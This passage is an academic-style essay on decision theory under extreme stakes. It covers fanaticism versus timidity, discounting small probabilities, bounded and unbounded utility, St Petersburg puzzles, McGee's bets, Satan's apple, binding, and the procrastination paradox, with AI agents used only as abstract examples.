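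The proof starts with any certain good. If timidity is false, we can always lower the probability slightly and make up for it with a bigger prize. Finitely many such steps bring the probability as close to zero as we like. If each gamble is better than the one before, and "better than" is transitive, the final gamble must be better than the certain good, which is recklessness. Beckstead and Thomas mostly set non-transitivity aside and examine timidity and recklessness.

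Timidity requires refusing some very attractive offers, though it may seem the natural choice. An agent with bounded utility will be timid, because extra years add almost nothing near the upper limit. Suppose a timid agent thinks a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives is at least as good as a 9.9% chance of saving any number, however large. Beckstead and Thomas imagine improving the 10% gamble in steps. Each step multiplies the number of people saved by ten in the same 99% of the cases where the gamble pays off, and reduces it by one in the other 1%. After 1,000 steps, the gamble offers a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1,003 people and saves nobody otherwise. A timid agent that accepts transitivity must reject at least one of these steps, although each step's only downside is a 0.1% chance of saving one person fewer.

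### Ignoring small probabilities

A more direct way to avoid fanaticism is to treat sufficiently small probabilities as zero. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in 1714, and the philosophers Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton have recently defended versions of it.

Smith argues that because real agents can't calculate probabilities with perfect precision, any rule they follow must allow a margin of error, including the rule that they may ignore outcomes with probability zero. If the margin is ε, they may also ignore outcomes with probability below ε. Wilkinson objects that this new rule would need its own margin, which would allow agents to ignore outcomes with probability below 2ε, then 3ε, and eventually all outcomes. Smith's preferred version also lets the cut-off vary between gambles. In a gamble with finitely many outcomes, the cut-off can be lower than the probability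 of the least likely outcome, so this version doesn't rule out fanaticism.

Monton argues that we live only once, and not long enough for chances of one in a quadrillion to average out. This counters a common defence of maximising expected value, that gains and losses average out over many choices. Wilkinson accepts that the argument has some force when people choose for themselves, but says moral choices are different because a great many agents make them. If all of those agents take long shots, some will eventually succeed.

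That reply works only if the gambles are independent, and gambles on an apparently impossible goal often aren't. If Dyson's scheme is physically impossible, a million donations to it will all fail. Monton's argument is therefore stronger when the small chance of success depends on a single disputed fact than when the gamble is an ordinary long shot, such as a lottery ticket.

Discounting small probabilities also has problems. In a lottery with a billion tickets, every result has a probability of one in a billion, and an agent can't ignore them all. Whether a probability is small enough to ignore also depends on how finely we describe the outcomes. Beckstead and Thomas give the example of a 50% chance of ten happy years. We can treat the ten years as one outcome, or divide them into countless slightly different lives, each with a probability below the cut-off. The value of the offer should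 not depend on which description we choose.

There is no obvious place to put the cut-off either. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore*, which argues for having one, admits that its position is somewhat arbitrary. A cut-off also doesn't help much on the deathbed. Someone who ignores probabilities below one in a million, and otherwise maximises expected years, will accept the devil's first 13,808 trades and refuse the next. That person still has about a 99.9999% chance of dying the same night. A cut-off of 1% would stop the trades after 4,602, leaving about a 1% chance of survival. A cut-off high enough to avoid the bad ending would have to be much higher, and would make the agent ignore risks that any sensible person insures against.

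Beckstead and Thomas repair the view with "tail discounting", which ignores the extremes of a gamble instead of its individual outcomes. An agent ignores the best and worst results if the combined probability of doing that well or that badly is below the cut-off, and uses them only to break ties. This deals with the billion-ticket lottery and the problem of description. But it is still timid, and it would not restrain the paperclip maker under goal (b). With the long shot ignored, all three plans score 0, so the tie-break applies and the machine chooses the fast run as before. Discounting can stop an agent from sacrificing something else it values for a tiny chance, but an agent with an all-or-nothing goal values nothing else.

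### Uncertainty about the rest of the universe

The most ambitious arguments for fanaticism concern events that our choices can't affect. Beckstead and Thomas compare two options. One has a reasonable chance p of creating a huge number of happy lives, N. The other has a minute chance q of creating a much smaller number, n. The first is obviously better. Now suppose that a distant galaxy, which we can't influence, will contain n happy lives in exactly those cases where the first option would succeed. The totals for the universe are then:

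| Option | With probability p | With probability q | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| First option | n + N | 0 | 0 |
| Second option | n | n | 0 |

Seen this way, the first option offers a bigger prize with a slightly lower probability, p instead of p + q. For some values of p, q and n, a timid agent must judge the first option no better than the second, however large N is. The agent's view of an easy choice has changed because of a galaxy that the choice doesn't affect. Wilkinson makes a similar objection using ancient Egypt instead of the galaxy, since we can't affect the past either.

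The philosopher Christian Tarsney has shown that uncertainty about distant events can give people reason to take long shots even if they reject fanaticism. His argument relies on stochastic dominance, a principle that few decision theorists reject. Under this principle, one option is better than another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value, and a higher chance of reaching some.

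Suppose an agent cares about the total value in the universe and is very unsure how much there is elsewhere. It can save one life for certain, or take a one-in-a-million chance of saving an enormous number. Saving one life determines whether the total reaches a given level only if the rest of the universe falls short of that level by one life or less, which is extremely unlikely if the amount elsewhere could be anywhere in a range of many millions. If the long shot succeeds, it makes up a shortfall of almost any size. For some bell-shaped distributions with slowly thinning tails, the long shot is better by stochastic dominance once the spread is at least the number of lives saved for certain divided by the long shot's probability of success, which here is a million lives.

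According to Wilkinson, Tarsney thinks our actual uncertainty about the number of inhabited planets is of this kind and favours long shots with probabilities down to one in a billion, and probably well below. For any given spread, the argument fails below some still smaller probability. Wilkinson responds that a little credence in much wider distributions may be enough to extend it. The argument doesn't apply to an agent that cares only about its own results, such as a machine that values only the clips it makes itself.

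Wilkinson also uses the result against people who reject fanaticism. Suppose the uncertainty is about the ancient Indus Valley, where historians still have a lot to learn. While the uncertainty remains, stochastic dominance requires such a person to prefer the long shot. Years of research would replace the uncertainty with a definite value, the same for both options, and whatever that value was, the person would no longer prefer the long shot. So the person knows in advance that learning more would reverse the preference, but must keep it until the research is done.

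### Russell's doubts

Russell doesn't find these arguments persuasive. The galaxy argument depends on separability, the principle that if one option is better than another, it stays better when we add the same background to both. Russell shows that separability conflicts with stochastic dominance when value can grow without limit.

Wilkinson gives a simple version of the proof in a later paper. Toss a coin. Option H gives a St Petersburg gamble if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, while option T does the reverse. The gamble pays 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on. H and T offer the same prizes with the same probabilities, so they are equally good. Now add H to both of them, as a background that depends on the same coin and the same gamble:

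| Probability | H plus H | T plus H |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0 | 2 |
| 1/4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1/8 | 8 | 8 |
| 1/16 | 16 | 16 |

T plus H is better than H plus H by stochastic dominance, since it yields 2 where H plus H yields nothing and otherwise matches it. Adding the same thing to two equally good options has therefore made one better than the other, which violates separability. So the galaxy argument rests on principles that can't all be true. Russell points out that weaker versions of these principles do support fanaticism, but finds every consistent position very strange and doesn't claim to know whether fanaticism is true.

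Wilkinson's later paper, *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, tries to rescue the argument by restricting separability to backgrounds that are statistically independent of the options. H is not independent of itself, so the contradiction disappears. Events in ancient Egypt are normally independent of our choices today, so Tarsney's result still applies, and with a wide enough independent background the long shot is better by stochastic dominance. The restricted principle then implies that the long shot is also better without the background, which is the fanatical conclusion.

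Adding H to H doubles a bet on heads, while adding H to T hedges it. This makes the restriction look reasonable, but Wilkinson admits that it can't be the justification. The restricted principle and stochastic dominance together imply almost everything in expected value theory, including indifference to risk in nearly every ordinary choice. An agent that accepts both must prefer a 51% chance of saving 200 lives to saving 100 for certain. Many people would refuse that gamble, and they can reasonably doubt even the restricted principle because of it.

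## The view that unbounded utility is the mistake

The gambles that a fanatical agent accepts depend on there always being a larger prize. Many decision theorists conclude that the agent's utility function is mistaken, and that a rational agent's utility must have an upper limit. An agent with such a limit may still pursue a goal it will probably never reach, but it will give up only a limited amount for the chance.

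One argument for this view is that unbounded utility recommends plainly foolish gambles. According to *Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization*, the economist Robert Aumann pointed out that if utility is unbounded, then for any probability, however small, some prize is so good that a person should give up a long and happy life for that chance of it. Someone who accepts fanaticism will accept this too. Other arguments aim to show that an agent with unbounded utility can't rank its options consistently, whatever it thinks of such gambles.

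### The St Petersburg gamble

Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If the first heads comes on toss *n*, the player receives 2^n units of utility, so the prize doubles with every tails. Each possible length of the game adds the same amount to the expected utility:

EU = (1/2 × 2) + (1/4 × 4) + (1/8 × 8) + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

The total grows without limit, so the gamble has infinite expected utility even though every prize is finite. Yet half of all players win 2, and only one in 512 wins more than 1,000.

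When Daniel Bernoulli discussed the gamble in 1738, the prizes were sums of money, and he suggested that each extra coin is worth less to someone who already has many. If utility is the logarithm of the money won, the gamble is worth the same as four coins for certain. But if the prizes are e^2, e^4, e^8 and so on, their utilities are 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the gamble's expected utility is infinite. The same problem can arise with any unbounded utility function, because for every *n* there is some prize with a utility of at least 2^n.

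A bound on utility makes the gamble's expected utility finite. If no prize can have a utility above 2^k, the gamble is worth exactly k + 1. A limit of about a million (2^20) makes it worth 21, and a limit of about 10^30 (2^100) makes it worth 101.

An agent cannot use expected utility to choose between options when it is infinite for all of them. A half chance of playing the gamble has the same infinite expected utility as the gamble itself, and so does the gamble plus a bag of gold. If an agent thinks every option has some chance, however small, of leading to such a gamble, it must assign them all the same infinite expected utility.

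Ord (2025), in *Evaluating the Infinite*, thinks the fault lies in the arithmetic. He uses the hyperreal numbers, an extension of the ordinary numbers with many different infinite values. One of them, ω, corresponds to the endless sequence 1, 2, 3 and so on. If we add the gamble's expected utility one level of utility at a time, the running total at level *n* is log₂(n), rounded down. The whole gamble is then worth log₂(ω), rounded down, and a half chance of it is worth half as much, as it should be. But the answer depends on the order of addition, because adding toss by toss would give ω, which is vastly larger. Ord also admits he has no principled reason for choosing ω as the unit.

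Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, argue that no number, finite or infinite, can be the gamble's fair value. The gamble is better than a version with no prizes after the first *n* tosses, and that version is worth *n*, so the gamble is better than any finite amount. But anything worth more than every finite amount is better than the gamble, because the gamble's prize is always finite. Everything the agent could have for certain is therefore either better or worse than the gamble.

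### A gamble that is worse than itself

The AI researcher Paul Christiano has shown that similar trouble arises without any calculation of expected utility. His argument concerns only which gambles an agent prefers, with A < B meaning that B is better than A. It doesn't assume that the agent can compare every pair of gambles, or even that its preferences are transitive. It shows that no agent can satisfy all of these conditions:

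- Antisymmetry. It is never the case that A < B and also B < A.
- Unbounded utilities. There is a baseline outcome X₀ and an endless series X₁, X₂, X₃, … in which each outcome is more than twice as good as the one before. In other words, a coin toss between X₀ and the next outcome in the series is always better than the current outcome for certain: X₁ < ½X₀ + ½X₂, X₂ < ½X₀ + ½X₃, and so on. A coin toss between X₀ and X₁ is also better than X₀.
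- Dominance. If every part of one gamble is worse than the matching part of another, and the parts have the same probabilities, then the first gamble is worse. In symbols, if Aᵢ < Bᵢ for every *i*, then Σ pᵢAᵢ < Σ pᵢBᵢ. This holds even when there are infinitely many parts.

Suppose a gamble gives 0 extra years of happy life with probability 1/2, 1 year with probability 1/4, 3 years with probability 1/8, 9 years with probability 1/16, 27 years with probability 1/32, and so on. The table describes this gamble in two ways.

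| Probability of this part | First description | Second description |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0 years | coin toss between 0 and 1 |
| 1/4 | 1 year | coin toss between 0 and 3 |
| 1/8 | 3 years | coin toss between 0 and 9 |
| 1/16 | 9 years | coin toss between 0 and 27 |

Both descriptions give the same chance of every outcome. In the second, every part has a 1/2 chance of 0 years, so the total chance of 0 years is 1/2. The chance of 1 year is half of 1/2, the chance of 3 years is half of 1/4, and so on down the table. But the second description is better than the first in every row. Dominance therefore implies that the gamble is worse than itself, which antisymmetry rules out.

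Christiano's stronger versions make it harder to accept the answer that dominance fails when a gamble has infinitely many parts. Suppose that outcomes can be bad without limit as well as good, and that a gamble gives 1 happy year with probability 1/2, 3 years of misery with probability 1/4, 9 happy years with probability 1/8, 27 years of misery with probability 1/16, and so on. If we pair the first outcome with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on, every pair is worse than nothing, because its misery outweighs its happiness. If we instead leave the first outcome unpaired and pair the second with the third, the fourth with the fifth, and so on, every part is better than nothing. The whole gamble is then both worse and better than nothing.

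This version assumes only a weak form of dominance, meaning that if every gamble in a mixture is better than some fixed outcome, so is the mixture, and likewise for worse. Christiano found it hard to think of a more basic rule for choosing under uncertainty. Another version assumes only that if every gamble in a mixture is exactly as good as the status quo, so is the mixture.

Christiano thought the easiest way out was to reject unbounded utilities, but he added that they describe what an agent wants, so it isn't clear that we are free to reject them. He thought anyone determined to keep them should probably stop using probabilities to represent uncertainty.

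### An agent that considers every computable world

*Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (de Blanc, 2007) showed that one much-studied type of ideal reasoner constantly has to judge the kind of gamble that produces these contradictions. The agent considers every hypothesis about the world that a computer program could express and that fits what it has observed. A program could compute, for each hypothesis, a positive lower bound on the probability the agent gives it. If such an agent's utility function is computable, its expected utilities converge if and only if the function is bounded.

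The proof uses a function B(n), the largest output that any of the first n programs produces before halting. B exceeds every computable function infinitely often. For each of these outputs, there is a hypothesis on which the world contains at least that much utility, or that much disutility. The lower bounds on the probabilities also shrink, but at a computable rate, so B is infinitely often large enough to offset them. In each of those cases, the probability multiplied by the size of the utility is at least 1. A sum with infinitely many terms of that size can't converge to a finite value.

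de Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, extended the result to agents that act and observe repeatedly. If utility is unbounded only in the upward direction, the expected utility of every policy is either infinite or undefined. If it is unbounded in both directions, the expected utility of every policy is undefined, and the agent can't use it to choose between policies.

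Experience doesn't help, because some hypotheses match everything the agent has seen so far but predict something extraordinary later, so the evidence never lowers their probability. Physical limits don't help either, because the agent gives some probability to worlds with different physics.

The key assumption is the lower bound on the probabilities. As in Pascal's Mugging, the stakes in simple hypotheses can grow much faster than the hypotheses' probabilities shrink. If probabilities fell fast enough as the stakes rose, the expected-utility sums would converge.

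de Blanc thought that a different assumption was the most questionable philosophically, namely that the agent's utility depends only on what it perceives. That is like assuming that people care about their perceptions of their families and not about the families. He also considered leaving out some computable worlds, or giving the agent a utility function that no program can compute, and noted that some functions of that kind are unbounded but still have finite expectations. He suggested that the simplest solution may be a bound.

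### McGee's bets

A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent accepts one by one but that together guarantee a loss. In 1999 the philosopher Vann McGee described one that works against any agent with unbounded utility. *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) presents it as a series of bets on a fair coin that will be tossed until it lands tails. Each dollar stands for one unit of utility.

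| Bet | The agent loses | The agent wins | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 if tails never comes | $3 if tails first comes on toss 1 | $1.50 |
| 2 | $4 if tails first comes on toss 1 | $9 if it first comes on toss 2 | $0.25 |
| 3 | $10 if tails first comes on toss 2 | $21 if it first comes on toss 3 | $0.125 |
| 4 | $22 if tails first comes on toss 3 | $45 if it first comes on toss 4 | $0.0625 |

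The series is infinite. Every bet is favourable, but an agent that accepts them all loses exactly $1 however the coin lands. For example, if tails first comes up on toss 2, the agent wins $9 on the second bet and loses $10 on the third.

An agent that accepts only the first four bets has an expected gain of about $1.94. It has a 7/8 chance of losing $1, and its profit comes entirely from a 1/16 chance of winning $45 on the fourth bet. With each further bet, the profit depends on a larger and less likely win. With infinitely many bets there is no last win, and the profit disappears. If utility were bounded, the bookmaker would eventually run out of prizes large enough to continue.

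Arntzenius and colleagues reply that an argument from such a book fails. An agent that judges each of finitely many bets favourable should also judge the whole package favourable, but this doesn't follow for infinitely many bets. They illustrate this with an infinitely divided apple, an example that involves no chance. The agent's real options are packages of bets. Accepting all the bets is bad, accepting the first million is good, and no package is best.

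They also argue that the puzzle doesn't depend on unbounded utility. The bookmaker could divide each bet among many people, so that each risks losing only $1 for a chance to gain more than $2, with the gain half as likely as the loss. Each person would be right to accept, even with bounded utility, and the bookmaker would still be sure of making $1 overall. Something similar can happen without gambling. If friends numbered 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on stand in an endless line, and each one after the first hands their own number of dollars to the friend in front, everyone ends up a dollar richer.

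If the bets arrive one at a time, an agent that can't commit itself in advance has good reason to take each one, so it takes them all and loses. Arntzenius and colleagues accept this consequence of the reply. In their view, the agent is still perfectly rational, and loses because it can't bind itself.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Trust in Bayes*, agreed that McGee's argument fails. The value of the infinite package isn't the limit of the values of the finite ones, so a rational agent's choice in the infinite case needn't be the limit of its choices in the finite cases. Neel Krishnaswami objected in the comments that this gives up the main attraction of expected utility, that an agent can evaluate its choices one by one and trust the total. Bounded utility restores that guarantee for bets like McGee's. Yudkowsky called the bound a hack and said he would rather change how he decides in infinite cases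 than change what he values.

### Two tickets and a taxi fare

Russell and Isaacs offer a case that doesn't need infinitely many bets. Lin, who values every dollar equally, owns a ticket for a St Petersburg gamble. A stranger across town has a ticket for another gamble with the same rules but a different coin, and offers to trade it, plus $100, for Lin's. The taxi there costs $50. If Lin regards the tickets as equally good, the trade leaves her $50 ahead, so she goes.

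As she arrives, she learns that the stranger's ticket has paid $16. Her own ticket is still worth more to her than any finite sum, so she keeps it and goes home $50 poorer. She would have done the same whatever the stranger's ticket had paid, so the trip was certain to leave her worse off than staying at home.

Foreseeing her change of mind wouldn't help Lin. Suppose instead that the stranger is on the way to tell her what her ticket has won, and will then offer her the other ticket in exchange for hers and $100. Lin knows that she will accept, whatever the news is. She would therefore pay $50 now to avoid hearing it, even though she could listen and refuse the trade.

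Lin's preferences violate what Russell and Isaacs call the Countable Sure Thing Principle. Under this principle, if B is at least as good as A given each possible answer to some question, then B is at least as good as A, even if the question has infinitely many answers. Most decision theorists accept the principle for questions with finitely many answers, partly because an agent that violates it will sometimes choose a plan that is certain to turn out worse than another, or pay to avoid information. Russell and Isaacs point out that the same reasons apply to the infinite version.

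The defence against McGee works less well here. For McGee's victim, every package of bets is worse than some other. But Lin could have stayed at home, and no other plan was certain to turn out better. One could still say, as Arntzenius and colleagues do of similar cases, that she was rational at each moment and was only unable to commit herself to a plan. Russell and Isaacs reply that the same defence would excuse people who violate the finite version.

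Strictly, their argument doesn't require a bound. It rules out any endless series of prospects in which each is at least twice as good as the last, but it allows an agent to have several levels of value, each infinitely better than the one below. In their example, Maggie would give up any chance of a trip to the park for the slightest increase in her chance of visiting the aquarium. Ordinary utility numbers can't represent this preference, but pairs of bounded numbers can, with the second number only breaking ties in the first.

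Russell and Isaacs end unsure what to think. They find the case for their principle strong, but the principle also condemns preferences that seem harmless. Arntzenius and colleagues imagine Methuselah, who says he would prefer any chance of extra life, however small, to a guaranteed dollar if the chance offered enough extra years. His preferences sound coherent, and they require unbounded utility.

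### Defending unbounded utility

Nobody can sell a St Petersburg ticket, since nobody can promise to pay without limit. Lin's problems matter to real agents only if their ordinary uncertainty contains something similar, and some defenders of unbounded utility deny that it must.

Scott Garrabrant, who works on the theory of rational agents, argued in a comment on Christiano's result that most of the problems arise only when utility grows too fast for the agent's probabilities. If a prize of *n* has probability 1/2^n, for example, the prizes have no upper limit but the expected utility is only 2. He proposed that an agent with unbounded utility could consider only gambles whose expectations converge, and it could still combine any finite number of them and learn from evidence. This proposal requires giving up the kind of prior that de Blanc studied, and Garrabrant accepted that only bounded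 functions converge under that prior.

Christiano's proof assumes that a mixture of infinitely many gambles is itself a gamble that the agent must be able to judge. Nate Soares, another researcher in the field, wasn't convinced that an agent's beliefs have to allow such mixtures. He guessed that a sound way of forming beliefs might make long St Petersburg games less likely than their simple descriptions suggest.

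Christiano replied that his actual uncertainty about how many happy people the universe might contain already seemed to have the St Petersburg form. Soares thought this was a good point but was not fully persuaded. Christiano also doubted that an agent could avoid the problem by considering only finitely many outcomes at a time. He argued that if a person might face any of infinitely many decisions in life, their parents' choices in raising them already had infinitely many possible outcomes.

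Lowering a hypothesis's probability because its stakes are high also makes an agent's beliefs depend on its values. If one agent cares about paperclips and another about people, they would have to disagree about how likely a world full of paperclips is, even with the same evidence. A reason for thinking that enormous stakes are rare would be more satisfying if it didn't depend on what the agent wants.

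Other defenders would weaken dominance. An agent could judge gambles only by their overall chances of reaching each level of value, as stochastic dominance does. The two descriptions in Christiano's table have the same overall chances, so this agent would treat them as the same gamble and no contradiction arises. The philosopher Mark Colyvan has proposed averaging the difference between two options across the ways things might turn out. This makes a St Petersburg gamble plus a dollar exactly a dollar better than the gamble alone. But for two independent gambles, such as Lin's and the stranger's, the average difference is undefined, so the method doesn't rank them. A defender might reject Russell and Isaacs's assumption that an agent can compare any two options.

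*utilitarianism is irrational or self undermining* notes that refusing to assign an expected utility to these gambles is not enough, because Russell and Isaacs state their principle in terms of preferences, not numbers. Goodsell (2023) gives a book-length defence of unbounded utility in *Unbounded Utility*. *Decision theory unbound* (2024), a shorter work on the same project, treats the puzzles as a reason to re-examine the most basic principles connecting probability and value, and aims to show that unbounded utility in ethics is compatible with an attractive decision theory. Anyone who defends unbounded utility in this way still has to say which part of Christiano's argument fails.

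Yudkowsky's best-known reply is that "the utility function is not up for grabs". If an agent wants ever more life, and a decision procedure fails because of that, the agent should replace the procedure and keep its values. Changing the values would redefine winning. This argument has some force against people who propose a bound only to make the mathematics easier. But a utility function represents preferences between gambles, and it exists only if those preferences are consistent enough. If Christiano is right, the preferences of someone who insists on unbounded utility may not meet that condition.

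Yudkowsky's example may not require unbounded utility. He said that, for any number of years N, he would not prefer an 80.0001% chance of living N years to an 80% chance of living for ever plus a 0.0001% chance of living a googolplex years (a googolplex is 10 to the power 10^100). Suppose that living for ever has utility 1 and no finite life has utility above 1/2. The first gamble is then worth at most about 0.4 and the second at least 0.8, so a person with bounded utility can share this preference.

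### The price of a bound

Bounding an agent's utility can change its choices between gambles without changing which outcomes it prefers. If its utility *u* is never negative, we can replace it with *u*/(1 + *u*), which keeps every outcome in the same order and never reaches 1.

It is much harder to say where the bound should go. Utilities can be rescaled, so the height of the bound means nothing in itself, but how quickly utility approaches it does matter. Let the utility of *n* happy lives be n/(n + k), so that *k* lives are worth half of the maximum. None of the arguments for a bound determines how large *k* should be.

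Suppose that *k* is ten billion. Adding a billion happy lives to an empty universe then raises utility by about 0.09. Adding a billion to a universe that already contains a trillion raises it by about 0.00001, less than 1/9,000 as much. Ord considers this a serious drawback of a bound, because it changes our values even in finite cases. We can no longer hold that another happy life is worth the same no matter how many others there are.

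A bound also makes the agent timid. With a trillion lives secure, it would refuse a 1% risk of losing them all, whatever it might gain. If utility has a lower bound as well, the agent becomes nearly indifferent to further suffering once things are bad enough. If utility has only an upper bound, a tiny chance of a sufficiently bad disaster can outweigh any possible gain.

McGee himself thought that a bound on utility was unreasonable. In a passage that Russell and Isaacs quote, he says a bound implies that, far enough in the future, a thousand years of utter happiness is worth less to us than a Snickers bar today. The example assumes that the Snickers bar adds the same amount of utility however happy the rest of our future is. Without that assumption, there is still the general worry that a bound would make us almost indifferent to our welfare in the distant future, when we should be able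 to care about it.

Making *k* very large avoids these results in ordinary cases, but it also makes the agent favor long shots again. If *k* is 10^100, an agent will pass up saving 1,000 lives for certain to take a one in 10^50 chance of saving 10^80. Its expected utilities are all finite and its preferences are consistent, but it behaves like a fanatic in any situation it is likely to meet.

### What a bound changes when the goal is out of reach

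If utility is bounded, every option has a finite expected utility, so an agent that has some doubt about whether its goal is impossible can at least compare its options. The bound also limits how much the agent will give up for the chance that the goal is achievable. If utilities run from 0 to 1, a one-in-a-million chance of any outcome is worth at most one millionth, so the agent won't give up a certain good worth a thousandth to get it.

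This protection works only if the agent values something else. The paperclip maker's all-or-nothing goal and the Arbital broomstick's goal were both already bounded, and both led to extreme behaviour.

A bound on utility also doesn't guarantee that there is a best option. In an example from Yudkowsky, an agent whose utility can't exceed $1 has $0.50 today. Someone offers to exchange it for $0.75 tomorrow, then for $0.875 the day after, and so on, halving the distance to $1 each time. Every exchange is an improvement, but an agent that always accepts never receives anything.

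*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a similar case for AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers all computable environments. The agent should eventually take a certain action, but taking it one step later is always better, so no policy is optimal. The paper requires the utility function to be continuous to ensure that an optimal policy exists. In Yudkowsky's example, the utility of waiting approaches 1 as the wait gets longer, so continuity would require waiting forever to have a utility of 1. Its utility is 0, so the function isn't continuous, even though it is bounded.

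Discounting the future can give the agent a best time to stop waiting in such cases. If each day of delay reduces the value of a payment by 10%, an agent offered $0.50 now does best to wait two days and take $0.875, which is worth about $0.71 today. Waiting a third day would lower that to about $0.68. But discounting makes the agent care less about a benefit simply because it comes later, and someone who wants to live for ever may find that as hard to accept as a bound on utility.

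## The view that the agent should settle for good enough

A maximiser needs a best option, and some choices don't have one. In the number game, for example, a player names any whole number and receives that much utility, but could always have named a larger one. An agent that wants only a good enough result can fix a level, name any number above it and stop.

### Choices with no best option

Arntzenius and colleagues think that when no option is best, decision theory may have nothing to offer beyond ranking the options. In their example, God lets someone choose any finite lifespan, and a longer life is always better. If the total utility can't pass some limit, a very large number of years brings the person close to it, so "pick a large number" is useful advice. If every year adds the same amount of utility, there is no limit to approach, and we can say only that asking for two years is better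 than asking for one.

Gambles can have the same structure. Suppose an agent starts with 100 units of utility and chooses in advance how many times to toss a coin. Each heads triples its utility, and a single tails reduces it to zero. The expected utility of *n* tosses is 100 × 1.5^n, so adding a toss always increases it. Ten tosses have an expected utility of about 5,770, but they leave the agent with nothing 1,023 times out of 1,024. If it tosses forever, it is certain to end up with nothing.

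Philosophers disagree about whether any choice in such a case can be rational. Tucker, in *How to Think About Satisficing*, calls these cases "Ever Better Situations" and reports that Roy Sorensen considers every choice in them irrational, while several others think a person may rationally pick some arbitrarily high level. Schmidtz (1992), one of those others, uses an example from John Pollock in *Rationality within Reason*. An immortal owns a bottle of wine that improves so quickly that it is always better to wait another day. The immortal can't defend any day as the best, but the only alternative to picking one is waiting forever, which is worse than drinking the wine on any day. Schmidtz concludes that it is rational to pick a day, such as New Year's Eve, even though New Year's Day would have been better.

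Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, adds satisficing to decision theory only for cases where no option is best. If there is a best option, the agent must take it. Otherwise, the agent may take any option whose expected utility is within a tiny margin of the upper limit or, if there is no upper limit, above some very large number. This second threshold is hard to apply, because "a trillion units of utility" means nothing until someone has chosen the unit.

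### Satan's apple

Maximising gives no answer in the number game, but in a puzzle from Arntzenius and colleagues it gives a clear answer at every step, and following those answers leads to disaster. Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces. Eve may take as many as she likes, but if she takes infinitely many, she loses her place in Eden. She cares most about staying, and after that about eating as much apple as possible. In Meacham's version, the first piece is half the apple and is worth 1/2, the next is a quarter and is worth 1/4, and so on, while losing Eden is worth −10.

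| Pieces Eve takes | Value of the apple | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The first | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| The first two | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| The first ten | 0.999 | 0 | 0.999 |
| All | 1 | −10 | −9 |

Satan advises Eve to consider one piece at a time. If she takes only finitely many other pieces, taking the first gets her more apple and she still stays in Eden. If she takes infinitely many others, she will lose Eden anyway and might as well have the extra piece. So she should take the first piece whatever she does about the rest. The same reasoning applies to every piece, so she takes them all and ends up nine units worse off than if she had taken none.

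For the case where Eve must decide about all the pieces at once, Arntzenius and colleagues reply, as they did to McGee's bets, that the step from each part to the whole is valid only in finite cases. If a pair of green trousers would improve any outfit in a wardrobe, the best outfit must include them, so the owner should wear them. But no set of apple pieces is best, so although adding the first piece would improve any set without it, it doesn't follow that Eve must take it. She should choose a large finite number of pieces, as in the number game.

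The puzzle is harder when the pieces come one after another. In Meacham's version, Satan offers the first piece after a minute, the second 30 seconds later, the third 15 seconds after that, and so on, and has offered them all within two minutes. If Eve is certain that taking a piece now won't affect what she does later, taking it is always better than refusing. She could plan to stop after a million pieces, but when Satan offers the next one she will have good reason to break the plan. Arntzenius and colleagues accept that she is then rationally required to take every piece, even though she can foresee the result.

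They make this easier to accept by replacing Eve with an endless line of advisers, each in a separate cubicle and in charge of one piece. Adviser 37 can't influence the others, and Eve is better off with piece 37 whatever they decide, so the adviser should recommend taking it. All the others should do the same, so Eve loses Eden even though no adviser has made a mistake.

Bartha, Barker and Hájek (2014), in *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*, call the source of the trouble "discontinuity at infinity". Eve's total approaches 1 as she takes more pieces, but taking them all is worth −9. They compare her with someone whose preferences run in a circle, who will pay for a series of trades that each look like an improvement and end up with the original item and less money. Many decision theorists treat this "money pump" as proof that circular preferences are irrational, but a similar scheme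 works against Eve, whose preferences have no obvious defect. Bartha and colleagues examine several possible solutions and conclude that if these fail, the puzzle shows that money-pump arguments are invalid. That would weaken one of the usual reasons for insisting that "better than" is transitive, which the argument about the devil's tickets assumed.

### Committing in advance

One solution is binding, which means committing irrevocably to a course of action. If Eve can bind herself at the start to take the first million pieces and no more, her position is the same as if she were deciding about all the pieces at once. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that rational agents should welcome this ability. If Eve lacks it, they excuse her, as they excused McGee's victim.

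The commitment would have to be perfect. Suppose that after the millionth piece Eve has a one in ten million chance of giving in to each new offer, independently of the others. Satan will make infinitely many more offers, so she is practically certain to accept infinitely many of them.

Meacham objects that an Eve who can bind herself faces a different problem from an Eve who can't. At each step, the first Eve can also choose to jump straight to the outcome of a whole plan. The fact that the second Eve would have done well in the first Eve's position does not excuse a theory that gives her terrible advice. Agents would also do better if they were omniscient, but we don't excuse a theory's bad advice to ignorant agents for that reason.

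The defence would be stronger if every rule of choice led agents who can't bind themselves to disaster. Meacham therefore describes a rule that doesn't. At each point the agent does what it would have bound itself to do at the outset, if it had been able to. It evaluates whole plans using the probabilities P₀ and utilities U₀ that it started with:

value of a plan = Σ P₀(outcome, given the plan) × U₀(outcome)

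If Eve follows this rule, she may stop after a million pieces without any special power of commitment. But when she refuses the next piece, she turns down something that would make her better off, given everything else she is going to do. Arntzenius and colleagues reject norms that apply only to whole sequences of choices. They argue that people face decisions one at a time and that someone who makes each decision rationally is beyond criticism.

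Neither binding nor Meacham's rule determines where Eve should stop. Every plan to stop after some number of pieces is worse than the plan to stop one piece later, so she still has to settle for a plan that is good enough.

### The procrastination paradox

An agent that can always act later may never act at all. Suppose a machine's goal is to press a button at least once, with no deadline. Each day, it presses the button unless it can prove that it will press it on some later day. It reasons that tomorrow it will follow the same rule, so it will either press the button then or have a proof that it will press it later still. Since its proofs are reliable, it concludes that it will press the button after today in either case and doesn't need to press it now. The machine reaches the same conclusion every day and never presses the button.

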